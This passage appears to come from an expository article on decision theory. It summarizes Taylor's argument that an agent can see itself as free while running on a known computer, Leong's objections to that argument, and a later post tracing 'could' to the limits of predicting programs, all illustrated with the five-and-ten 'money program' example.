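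Taylor also tries to show that an agent can regard itself as free while believing that a particular computer produces its actions. She begins with an agent that observes and acts, and interprets physical claims in terms of how the agent could test them. "If I take the five, I will see five dollars" is testable because the agent can take the five and look. The money program never takes the five, so it never tests its belief about the five, but the belief is still testable.

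The agent can also test "I run on this computer" by checking the computer's records against its own observations and actions. It might try to make the claim false by simulating the computer up to some moment and then doing the opposite of what the simulation shows. But by the time the simulation reaches that moment, the moment has passed. A faster computer outside could finish the simulation in time and report the result, but the report would be a new input that might change the result. Taylor concludes that freedom and determinism are compatible because of limits on what the agent can know.

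Those limits matter more for an agent that would defy a prediction than for the money program, which takes the ten even after someone correctly announces that it will. Leong objects on different grounds that an agent that reasons as though it had several options may just be using a convenient model, much as someone may round numbers in a sum without believing they are whole. He also thinks that testing a theory requires only "if I ran this experiment", not "I could have run it". On either version, Taylor's account starts from claims about what actions lead to, so it doesn't explain what makes those claims true when nobody takes the action.

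The account is still compatibilist, and it supports letting the program treat both bills as options. It gives weaker support to the claim that taking the five would yield five dollars, because two programs could make different predictions about taking the five and never test them.

A later post, *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving “Couldness”*, traces "could" to the fact that no procedure can predict what every program will return, so in general neither the agent nor an outsider can know what the agent will choose. Its author published it with a note that they no longer endorsed it. A reader pointed out that the argument covers all programs at once, and that we can often prove what a particular program will do, as we can for the money program.
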